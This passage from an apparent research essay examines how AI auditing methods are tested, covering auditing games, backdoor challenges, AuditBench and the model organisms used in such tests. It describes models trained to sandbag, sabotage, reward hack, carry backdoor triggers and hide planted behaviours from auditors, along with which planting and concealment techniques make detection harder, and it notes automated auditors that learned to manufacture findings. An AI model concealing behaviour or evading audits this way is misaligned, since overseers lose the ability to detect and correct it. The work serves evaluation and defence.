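Three successes in four attempts sound like a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be very different. The lower end of the usual exact 95% interval is the rate p at which three or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%:

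1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The intervals are even less informative when the teams are divided by access.

| Teams | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 of 4 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
| Weights and training data | 3 of 3 | 0.29 to 1 |
| API only | 0 of 1 | 0 to 0.98 |

These figures treat the teams as independent samples of comparable auditors. Because all four teams audited the same model, the figures estimate how often such teams would find this particular objective, not hidden objectives in general. For the share of hidden objectives that at least one good team would find, the game provides only one success in one attempt, which gives an interval from 0.03 to 1.

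Estimating a success rate of about 75% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points would require roughly 72 independent targets. Nobody is likely to build that many for human auditors if each takes months.

A small sample matters less when the question is whether a task is possible at all. A team is unlikely to guess by luck that a model's objective is to exploit reward-model biases, so each of the three correct answers is strong evidence that the team had found real clues, but not evidence of how often teams would succeed elsewhere.

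### A game with a referee and harmless decoys

Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) organized a game about it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the nonprofit FAR.AI, and added several controls. The red and blue teams had three or four members each, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's report.

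The red team supplied five models per game. Some were sandbagging and some were benign, so a blue team that accused every model would lose. The red team could give the benign models odd but harmless habits, within limits that the referee checked. For a clear win, the blue team had to:

- assign at least 90% confidence to every sandbagging model,
- assign no more than 50% to any benign one,
- support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

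The teams first played a trial game to check the handover of the models and look for information leaks. The blue team had 40 person-hours for the trial and 240 for the final game, or 48 per model. The hours counted only from when the team received the models, so it could prepare its methods in advance. Blue team members had to report any accidental exposure to the red team's secrets.

Taylor and colleagues had ten models and a single blue team, so they give no estimated detection rate or statistical guarantees. The final game included two sandbagging models, and even a team that had caught both could have claimed only, with 95% confidence, that its detection rate was above about 16%. Taylor and colleagues also caution that when a method works after the game, with the answers known, this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with it.

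### What a credible game needs

The red team should be independent of the developers of the method under test, who know what the method can find and may unintentionally plant a mechanism that suits it. The red team can also gain an unfair advantage if it chooses the conditions of the game. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a game about sabotaged research rather than interpretability, in which a neutral "gray team" selected the research questions, set the budgets and ruled on disputes.

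The organizers should also decide in advance what counts as success, including when the model has learned something other than what the red team intended. Casper had to decide this for his second puzzle after seeing the solution. Requiring the intended answer would have meant rejecting a good explanation of the network, but accepting other answers makes it easier to declare success after the fact.

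Auditing games can measure false alarms only if they include models with no planted mechanism. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that automated auditors needed practice on benign models to keep their false alarms low. Under some scoring rules, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings. Human auditors who know that every model has a planted mechanism have a similar incentive to keep looking until an oddity seems suspicious.

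An auditing game needs a black-box team with the same time and similar skill to show that interpretability made a difference. The organizers should also publish every failed attempt, because otherwise readers can't tell whether three successes came from four teams or from forty.

None of the four contests meets all five requirements.

| Requirement | Casper's puzzles | SaTML competition | Hidden-objective game | Sandbagging game |
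|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent red team | Yes | Partly | Separate team, but Anthropic ran the game | Separate team within one study |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Relaxed for the second puzzle | Yes | Fixed objective, free-form answers | Yes, with numerical thresholds |
| Clean control models | No | No | No | Yes |
| Black-box comparison | Only by accident | No | One team | Same team used both approaches |
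| Failures published | Partly | Yes, for the secret trojans | Yes | Yes |

The SaTML competition only partly meets the first requirement, because Casper had helped both to plant the trojans and to develop two of the methods used. Hieu Minh Nguyen used one of these methods unchanged, and Yun's team modified the other. The unchanged method found only one of the four secret triggers, so there is no sign that Casper's dual role helped it. Casper mentions that several people got stuck on his earlier puzzles, but he does not count the attempts.

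### Games in 2026

No one seems to have repeated Marks's format of several blinded human teams investigating the same target in 2026. In the closest test from a company, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch models trained to sabotage the company. One person, working with an automated auditing agent, identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two benign models.

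The benign models make this test more informative than one with only saboteurs, but two are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in two attempts, the 95% interval still reaches 84%. The test was also easier than Marks's in an important respect, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

The trading firm Jane Street opened a harder contest to the public in February 2026. It had planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and provided a smaller model for practice. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights and an interface for chatting with the models and reading their internal values. The training reportedly took 20,000 GPU-hours, which is within the estimated range for the whole February 2021 round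 of TrojAI, a round that produced more than 3,400 networks.

tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarizes the firm's results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, and three found both the trigger and the behavior in the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. Interpretability may have helped some entrants. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial success with white-box methods, which examine the network itself, after prompting and reading activations had failed. But few people have the hardware to run such large models, so many entrants could not make full use of the weights. The number of solvers also gives no success rate without the number of people who made a serious attempt.

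The practice model shows why the organizers should test a planted mechanism before they fix the official answer. Its intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded to any mention of pi. An entrant who reported the broader trigger would have described the model more accurately than the intended answer did.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, announced in 2026, offers seven models: one that demonstrates the mechanism, five decoys and one with a live trigger. The organizer published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the launch, so any later change to the answer could be detected. Entrants must recover the exact trigger sentence. Anyone can verify it by giving it to the model, so no judge is needed, but an entrant who correctly explains how the backdoor works without finding the sentence receives no credit.

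## Automated auditors and published suites of planted behaviours

A human team can investigate each target only once, but researchers can restart a language-model agent with no memory of earlier attempts. They can therefore run the same investigation hundreds of times, with and without a given tool, and count how often the agent succeeds.

### Anthropic's first auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the same game as the four human teams, investigating the model trained to please its grader. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate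 to 42%. Ten independent investigations with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 75% of the time, but someone would still have to distinguish the success from the failures.

Anthropic compared many runs of the agent and found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. The effects of the two could not be separated in the game with human players. The researchers used the same game to develop and test the agent, and they warn that the results may be unrepresentative even though they took steps to limit overfitting. The agent also failed in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that doesn't help an agent might still help a person.

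Two other agents worked on larger sets of models. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance, and 88% of its runs separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for anything concerning and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

### The design of AuditBench

Repeating a game on one model gives a precise success rate, but only for that model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* therefore provides 56 target models, all based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They cover 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

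*AuditBench* includes four models for each behavior, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of hiding it. To plant a behavior, the researchers trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. To hide it, they collected conversations in which the model confessed and had another model rewrite the confessions. They then trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and another through Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalizes the original confessions. According to the March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench*, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage and on about 2% after KTO.

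The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target in all 13 configurations and has one added tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether any of them captures the planted behavior. The experiment ran each configuration 16 times on each of the 56 targets, for a total of 11,648 runs in which the agent wrote about 291 million tokens.

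The 896 runs in each configuration are not independent tests, because they cover only 14 behaviors. If they were independent, a success rate of 35.5% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the agent found each behavior either every time or never, there would in effect be only 14 tests, and the margin for new behaviors would be about 25 points. Comparisons between tools are more precise than that, because every tool is tested on the same models.

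### Results with different tools

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the target. Prefilling forces the target's answer to begin with chosen words, user sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a text with no chat format. *AuditBench* tests each tool in a basic form, where the agent writes the inputs itself, and a scaffolded form, where a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent receives all the results.

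| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Two of the five white-box tools steer the target by adding a vector to its activations, one toward honesty and the other toward the kind of answer that prefilling produces. The other three are sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next word.

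On models that had learned the behavior from documents and been trained to hide it with SFT, the white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on SFT models that had learned the behavior from conversations. On KTO models, they lowered success by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Averaged over all four groups, a typical white-box tool did about as well as chat alone.

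In a discussion of *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong, one reader found this surprising because the makers had trained the targets to resist only black-box attacks, which should have favored the white-box tools. The reader considered it significant evidence against using current interpretability methods for auditing. Another replied that it is mainly evidence against these particular tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals. The second interpretation fits better, because the experiment tested five tools, all used by one fairly small agent.

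### Evidence that the agent does not use

*AuditBench* also tested whether the tools produced good evidence, without running an investigation. In one test, a model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behavior. In the other, a judge who knew the behavior decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not improve the agent's success rate. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

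It gives three explanations. First, agents neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never used it. Second, a tool can distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Third, models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led agents to follow false leads.

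Third, agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

Part of the gap may come from how the makers measured it, since the judge had the answer and the agent did not. The test with ten guesses avoids this problem because the guessing model isn't given the answer either. The tests also used somewhat different material from what the agent received. For sparse autoencoders, for example, the tests used features from a single prompt, while the agent received features from 50.

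### Development models in the totals

Full runs of the agent were too expensive to repeat for every design decision, so the makers developed the tools using the cheaper tests on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 models cover six behaviors, each planted in both ways and hidden through SFT. The makers tried nine strengths for steering, 11 thresholds for filtering the autoencoder's features and 15 for the logit lens, and kept the settings that worked best on these models.

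This guard limits tuning to a known part of the suite, but the reported totals include that part. For Animal Welfare, one of the six behaviors, the paper counts 64 runs per tool, or 16 on each of four models, two of which were used for development. It gives no totals that exclude the 12 development models.

The published figures are still enough to check the main result. Scaffolded text completion beat chat alone by 22.5 points, equivalent to success on 12.6 more models out of 56. Chat alone found Animal Welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so the tool could have improved on it in at most 4 of the 32 runs on that behavior's two development models, or 0.25 of a model. Even if chat alone failed every run on the other ten development models and the tool succeeded in all of them, the 12 development models would account for only 10.25 of the 12.6. The tool's lead on the remaining 44 models is therefore at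 least 5 points.

The case for the white-box tools is weaker. They helped only on one group of 14 models, six of which the makers had used for development. The paper's main example of a sparse autoencoder helping comes from one of those six, a model that argues against AI regulation. The autoencoder raised the agent's success on this model from 1 of 16 runs to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. The gain on this model alone adds almost 6 percentage points to the oracles' average over the group. A separate average for the other eight models would show whether the benefit extends beyond the models on which the makers chose the settings.

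### Ten guesses and one judge

The agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. It is told that a planted behavior exists and is encouraged to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports that many. Since all 56 models have a planted behavior, the suite can't measure how often the agent would report one in a harmless model. The 58% success rate means that the right answer was somewhere on the agent's list 58% of the time. That is much less useful than a single correct answer, because an auditor would have to check every candidate.

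Ten guesses also give the judge ten chances to accept a wrong one. If it accepted each wrong guess with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, it would pass about 10% of failed investigations. If it also rejected 5% of correct answers, a true success rate of 30% would appear as 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.5%, the same as the result for chat alone. These errors would not change the ranking of the tools if they were equally common for all of them, but a tool that led the agent to write broader guesses could gain an advantage.

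The judge is instructed to reject vague or general observations, but *AuditBench* reports no error rate for it. Having the judge compare each list of guesses with the behavior of a different model would provide an estimate with little extra work. Any matches would be either mistakes by the judge or guesses so common that they fit many models. People could then check a sample of the verdicts. A judge from another company would also help, because Claude models wrote the training data, carried out the investigations and judged the results, and may overlook the same things.

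A bigger threat is that the agent may have read about the suite in training. If it knew the list of 14 behaviors, it could name any ten and be right for about 71% of the models without examining them, which would beat every tool in the table. Its instructions would also remind it of the list, because they name PRISM-4 and Nexus Research, the fictional model and company that appear throughout the suite. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out months before AuditBench, so it could not have read the paper, but newer agents could have. Evaluators can ask an agent for ten guesses before it has any access to the target, much as Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit. If those guesses are already good, the agent's later score is not evidence about the tools.

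### What publication makes possible

The AuditBench release includes the models, the training data, the code that produces them and the agent, so outsiders can check whether the models behave as described. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this for a version of the suite based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They set criteria in advance for how clearly a model had to show its stated behaviour, and used them to select seven models on which to test their own auditing method. Other evaluators could run a similar check before they blame a tool for an agent's failure to find a behaviour.

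The makers found a serious fault in the suite themselves. When they scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations, about a fifth contained messages in which the target also wrote the user's reply. Almost all of these came from KTO models, because on average 11.2% of the training pairs in the KTO data had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. If the suite had been hidden, only its owner could have discovered this. The makers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The success rate for chat alone, which *AuditBench* had first reported as about 37%, became 35.5%.

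But developers can now test new methods on the same 56 models as often as they like. Within weeks, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported the first large improvement. In *Introspection Adapters*, they trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviors it has learned. With this tool, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. These comparisons seem to predate the correction, after which scaffolded text completion reached 58.0%, so the lead may be much smaller than it appeared.

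Three of the seven researchers had also worked on AuditBench. The team trained the adapter on other models with planted behaviors, not on the suite itself, but according to a footnote, they chose the mix of training models that gave the best overall performance. They used a different mix for a separate test on sandbagging models because it did better on that test. These choices may have caused some adaptive overfitting, although nobody knows how much.

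Other developers use the suite in similar ways. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) tracked the AuditBench score of a related method throughout training. Without the paper's improvement, the score peaked early and then declined slightly, so anyone who stopped at the peak would be fitting the method to the test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% on the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty steering. It attributes the gain to a better steering technique and new data for finding the honest direction. That may be right, but a test on unpublished behaviors would be much stronger evidence.

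### Publishing the pipeline and hiding the targets

A test owner could publish the code and the old models but plant new, undisclosed behaviors for each evaluation:

1. The owner writes descriptions of the new behaviors and publishes a hash of them.
2. The owner runs the public pipeline, checks that each model shows its behavior, and adds some harmless models.
3. Developers submit their tools as code, and the owner runs the same agent with each tool on the hidden models.
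4. After the evaluation, the owner releases the models and descriptions so that outsiders can check them.

Outsiders could still inspect the method of planting from the start, and knowing the 14 old behaviors would no longer help an agent.

The training details in *AuditBench* allow a rough estimate of the compute needed for training, assuming 1,000 tokens per example, six operations per parameter for each token, and a sustained 150 trillion operations a second on an A100.

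| | Conversations | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples per behavior | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Tokens | 6 million | 40 million |
| A100 hours to plant one behavior | 4.7 | 31 |

Planting 14 new behaviors in both ways would take about 500 hours. If the second stage, which teaches the 56 models to hide their behaviors, needs as much computation per model as the conversations do, it would add about 260 hours. The total of 760 hours is less than 5% of the lowest estimate for TrojAI's February 2021 round, which produced far more networks. At $2 an hour, the computation would cost about $1,500, and generating 644 million tokens of training text at $5 per million would add about $3,200. The actual cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out rejected drafts, failed models, the audits themselves and the staff who invent and check the behaviors. Even several times that total would be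 modest for a shared test.

Behaviors can clearly be planted on a much larger scale. Shenoy and colleagues built 682 models with known behaviors to train and study their adapters, though most of the models are too simple or too similar to one another to serve as a varied test. Hubinger's estimate of several months for the first hidden-objective model therefore no longer applies to behaviors like those in AuditBench, but it may still apply to a general objective that a model pursues in many ways.

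Outside teams have reused parts of the pipeline. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeated the planting procedure for four of the published behaviors. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted new biases in models for clinical use and audited them with a similar agent. The closest match is *Distill to Detect* (2026), which ran the public AuditBench agent 30 times per model on a set of models with new hidden preferences, such as for owls or Fanta. The agent was told only to look for some kind of preference. Such narrow targets make reports easier to judge, because the judge only has to check whether a report names the planted preference.

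The researchers in these studies planted the behaviours for their own experiments, so the people developing the methods already knew the targets, although the agent did not. Treutlein and colleagues kept their saboteurs secret from the human auditor, but they tested one company's audit and did not compare methods from different developers. No one seems to have run an evaluation in which an independent party plants undisclosed behaviours and scores tools that others submit.

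Even with new behaviors, developers could still tune a tool to the traces that the public pipeline leaves in a model. As with generated circuits, the owner could detect this by planting some of the hidden behaviors with a second, unpublished procedure. Results from chat alone could serve as the baseline for any difference in difficulty between the two groups of behaviors.

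## Whether planted mechanisms are a fair test

Most people who use interpretability methods want to find behavior that nobody planted. A score on planted behaviors is useful to them only if it predicts how well the method would do on behavior that arose in ordinary training. It may not, because the usual ways of planting a behavior leave marks that ordinary training does not seem to leave, and because scores vary widely with the technique the red team uses.

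### Traces in the activations

Researchers call a language model with a planted behavior a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. They usually make one by fine-tuning an existing model on a narrow set of texts that all show or describe the behavior. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether this fine-tuning leaves a recognizable mark on the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes a text.

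They examined 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last had learned to love cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers. The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other.
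2. They averaged the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. They turned each average difference into words. One way was to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and record which tokens came out. The other was to add it to the model's activations while the model answered an unrelated request.

Although the web texts were unrelated to the planted behaviors, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to them, depending on the type of organism and the model. For the cat-loving model, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference while this model wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included a "cozy cat coffee".

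Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no traces. The standard for this was fairly low, since "cake baking" was a sufficient answer for a model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes. The agent with traces gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30%.

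Training a chat assistant on varied conversations, by contrast, left little or no trace. A method that relies on such traces could therefore do well on model organisms but find nothing in a model whose unwanted behavior came from broad training. Such a method also needs a clean version of the model for comparison, as did the two best entries in the SaTML competition.

### Diluting the training data

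The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by favoring cakes whatever the prompt. To check this, Minder and colleagues took the part of the fine-tuned models' activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original models' values. The models then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well. On ordinary web text, two of the three models improved, as one would expect if the constant bias had been hurting their predictions. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse, but replacing other parts of its activations had a similar effect.

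Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 web texts. Even 4,000 web texts clearly weakened the traces. When the two amounts were equal, the agent's average grade was at most 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

But dilution can also weaken the behavior. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, diluting with 4,000 web texts removed the traces almost completely, but it also made the model less likely to treat the false facts as true. A weaker behavior is harder for any method to find, so part of the drop may be unrelated to realism.

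### Seven ways to plant the same habit

To separate the two effects, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) varied how a behavior was planted while keeping its strength roughly constant. The behaviors were three harmless habits: repeating false claims about baking (such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F), favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The target models were 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

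Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. They use demonstrations of the habit, documents that express it indirectly, or preference pairs, which teach the model to favor an answer with the habit over one without it. Each of the three is used with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method adds the habit during OLMo's original post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The researchers rebuilt the part of this stage that uses preference pairs and changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs.

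Combining three habits, two base models and seven methods gives 42 model organisms. Another 19 repeat some of these with the training data in a different order or from a different source, for a total of 61.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate to match the strength of each habit across models, then counted how often each model showed the habit on 435 relevant prompts. Nearly all versions came within six percentage points of the one planted during post-training. For the OLMo models in the main comparison, the match was close for submarines, which they mentioned 75% to 81% of the time, but loose for Italian food, where the rates ranged from 9% to 15%. The strongest Italian food version showed the habit about 1.6 times as often as the weakest.

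The researchers then tried four interpretability techniques on the differences between each model and a version without the habit. Three of them (activation oracles, steering and the logit lens) also appear in *AuditBench*. The fourth, the Jacobian lens, is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in the activations from layer to layer.

The submarine models show how much the training method matters. The logit lens score is the average probability on words related to the habit, so a higher score means the habit is easier to read.

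| How OLMo learned the habit | Mentions submarines | Score, last layer | Score, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs during post-training | 80.5% | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.10 | 0.073 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 0.21 | 0.101 |
| Demonstrations, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Demonstrations, alone | 75.2% | 0.69 | 0.003 |

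The highest score in the last layer is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentions submarines most often. The model that is easiest to read in the last layer is the hardest to read one layer earlier. For the other two habits, many of the logit lens scores were no higher than noise, so they can't confirm this pattern.

Random variation in training probably does not explain the spread. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the scores barely changed. But most techniques scored poorly on those models, which left little room for variation.

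### Harder versions of the same habit

Activation oracles gave similar results. A language model that did not know the habit tried to name it from the oracles' descriptions, and was right 41.1% of the time on average for the trained models but only 10.8% for those with the habit planted during post-training. For both oracles and steering, the models with the habit planted this way had the lowest or second-lowest scores for almost every habit and base model. The exception was the logit lens on Italian food, where such a model scored highest, but in a layer where Szablewski and colleagues found the scores indistinguishable from noise.

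Distillation made the habits harder to find and took far fewer resources. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers to relevant prompts. Here, each teacher was one of the model organisms. The researchers made 96 students, each from a different base model than its teacher's. A student that shares its teacher's base model can absorb the teacher's preferences from unrelated data, as the cat-loving model did from numbers.

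| Model organisms | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| Students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training is easier to detect partly because the training texts have an unnatural style. A student model learns the habit only from the teacher's ordinary prose. This difference would explain the drop in detection, but they did not test that explanation separately.

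Unrelated data did not reliably hide the habits. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, it lowered the accuracy of activation oracles substantially in two cases, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Differences in study design may explain the conflict with Minder and colleagues. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the habit equally strong, so the unrelated data could not hide it by weakening it. Their document-trained models were also trained on at most 1,440 samples, compared with at least 40,000 in the earlier study. Less fine-tuning leaves weaker traces, so there may have been little for the unrelated data to remove.

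The same difference appears in much larger models. In *AuditBench*, the best tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models whose behaviors were hidden through SFT and 82.6% on those whose behaviors were hidden through KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. The makers did not match the behaviors for strength, so some of this gap may come from weaker behavior rather than better concealment.

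### Two methods that swap places

A red team's choice of planting technique can change the ranking of interpretability methods, as well as their scores, if the technique affects some methods more than others. Suppose method A involves comparing a model's activations with those of the original model, and method B involves asking the model many varied questions. If a red team plants the same 20 behaviors first with documents and then by distillation, the two methods could rank differently each time.

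| Planting technique | Found by method A | Found by method B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Distillation | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

A test that used only documents would put method A well ahead, and one that used only distillation would put method B ahead. The ranking on a mixed test depends on the proportions. If a share p of the targets comes from documents, the expected success rates are

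A: 0.80p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.60p

B: 0.50p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.05p

The two methods should find the same number of targets when p is 0.25/0.55, or about 45%. With ten targets of each kind, method A should find 10 and method B 9.5. With five targets from documents and 15 from distillation, method A should find 7 and method B about 9.

*AuditBench* found such a reversal. White-box tools beat chat alone on document-trained models that had been taught to hide their behaviors through SFT, but did worse than chat on those taught through KTO. A red team can favor a method unintentionally. If it plants every behavior with documents because the code is freely available, it gives an advantage to methods that detect the traces documents leave.

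### More techniques at equal strength

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method on model organisms made with many planting techniques, and not treating the result on any single model as meaningful. Outperforming other methods under all of these techniques is much stronger evidence for a method than doing so under only the most common one. However, the number of models needed rises quickly. Planting the 14 behaviors in *AuditBench* in seven ways in each of two base models would take 196 models instead of 56.

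If the ranking changes with the technique, the results that matter most are those from the organisms that most resemble models with natural problems. Nobody yet knows which organisms those are, and a low score is not evidence that an organism is realistic. Distilled organisms also come from narrow fine-tuning of a finished model. A red team that used only the hardest techniques could bias the test against interpretability methods, just as the standard techniques may bias it in their favor. Even the most realistic method in *The Model Organism Lottery* changed only one stage of post-training. The researchers expect habits from earlier stages to be harder to find but have not tested this.

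They also want test owners to match the strength of a behavior across planting techniques and publish the rates, so that differences in strength can't explain differences in scores. But two models can show a behavior equally often on relevant prompts and still differ on other prompts. A language model could often guess the planted behavior of the OLMo models that learned about submarines from documents by reading their ordinary answers to unrelated prompts, so Szablewski and colleagues left these models out of their main results.

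They also planted each habit at only one strength, so their results do not show how fast a method's success falls as a behavior becomes rarer. This matters because a dangerous behavior might appear in far fewer than 9% of relevant answers.

### Checking the organisms for damage

Fine-tuning can harm a model in ways that a count of the planted behavior misses. *How to train your model organism* gives an example from the cake models: two showed the false beliefs equally often, but one answered an ordinary question by repeating itself. It proposes checking each organism against the original model before using it in a test:

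- The organism should show the behavior when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It should keep its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning should be hard to tell apart from the original model's.
- Its activations on unrelated text should not reveal the subject of the fine-tuning.

Some published model organisms differ from the original model in more than the planted mechanism. Pando is a suite of models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. In a sample of 80 of these models, chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and the score for natural reasoning was 47%, where 100% means that a judge can't tell the two models apart. Retraining the same rules with preference pairs repaired much of the damage.

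Interpretability tools also tended to reveal a model's habit better when the model was less damaged. Across 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, logit lens performance had a correlation of +0.76 with general knowledge, +0.61 with chat quality and +0.58 with natural reasoning. If damage simply made the habit easier to detect, these correlations would be negative.

The relationship does not hold for every behavior. *How to train your model organism* also examined 163 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one of three planted medical biases. Among models that chose rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient was a woman, the Jacobian lens tended to show less evidence of the bias in those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40). Among models that preferred low doses for Asian patients, it tended to show more evidence in those with better medical accuracy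 (correlation +0.49).

These correlations do not prove that damage makes a tool succeed or fail. The 19 OLMo organisms cover only three habits, and the same correlations could arise if the habit that required the least training happened to be the easiest to read. But a test owner who discards damaged organisms should expect the scores to change, in a direction that may depend on the behavior.

One repair is to average the weights of the fine-tuned model and the original:

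W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(fine-tuned)

Setting q = 1 gives the full organism, and q = 0 gives the original model. One organism was biased towards recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and reducing q to 0.8 left this bias about as frequent as before. As q fell further, medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered almost completely, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too rare for the organism to qualify.

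Published advice conflicts on whether to mix unrelated data into the training data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible, to remove the traces in the activations. *How to train your model organism* advises against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons on the medical models. Those models had almost no activation traces to remove. A test owner can settle the question for a particular set of organisms by measuring how the added data affects both the traces and the reasoning.

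Passing every check shows only that an organism resembles the original model, which did not have the problem, so the organism may still differ from a model with a natural problem. *How to train your model organism* also acknowledges the risk of Goodharting, where red teams tune their organisms to these particular scores without making them more realistic in other respects.

### Behavior that nobody planted

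Ordinary training also produces odd behavior, including the natural trojans that complicated TrojAI's answer key, but no one writes down the cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid this problem by asking whether a given change to the prompt would change the behavior, which an experiment can answer.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. They run a target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
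2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them.
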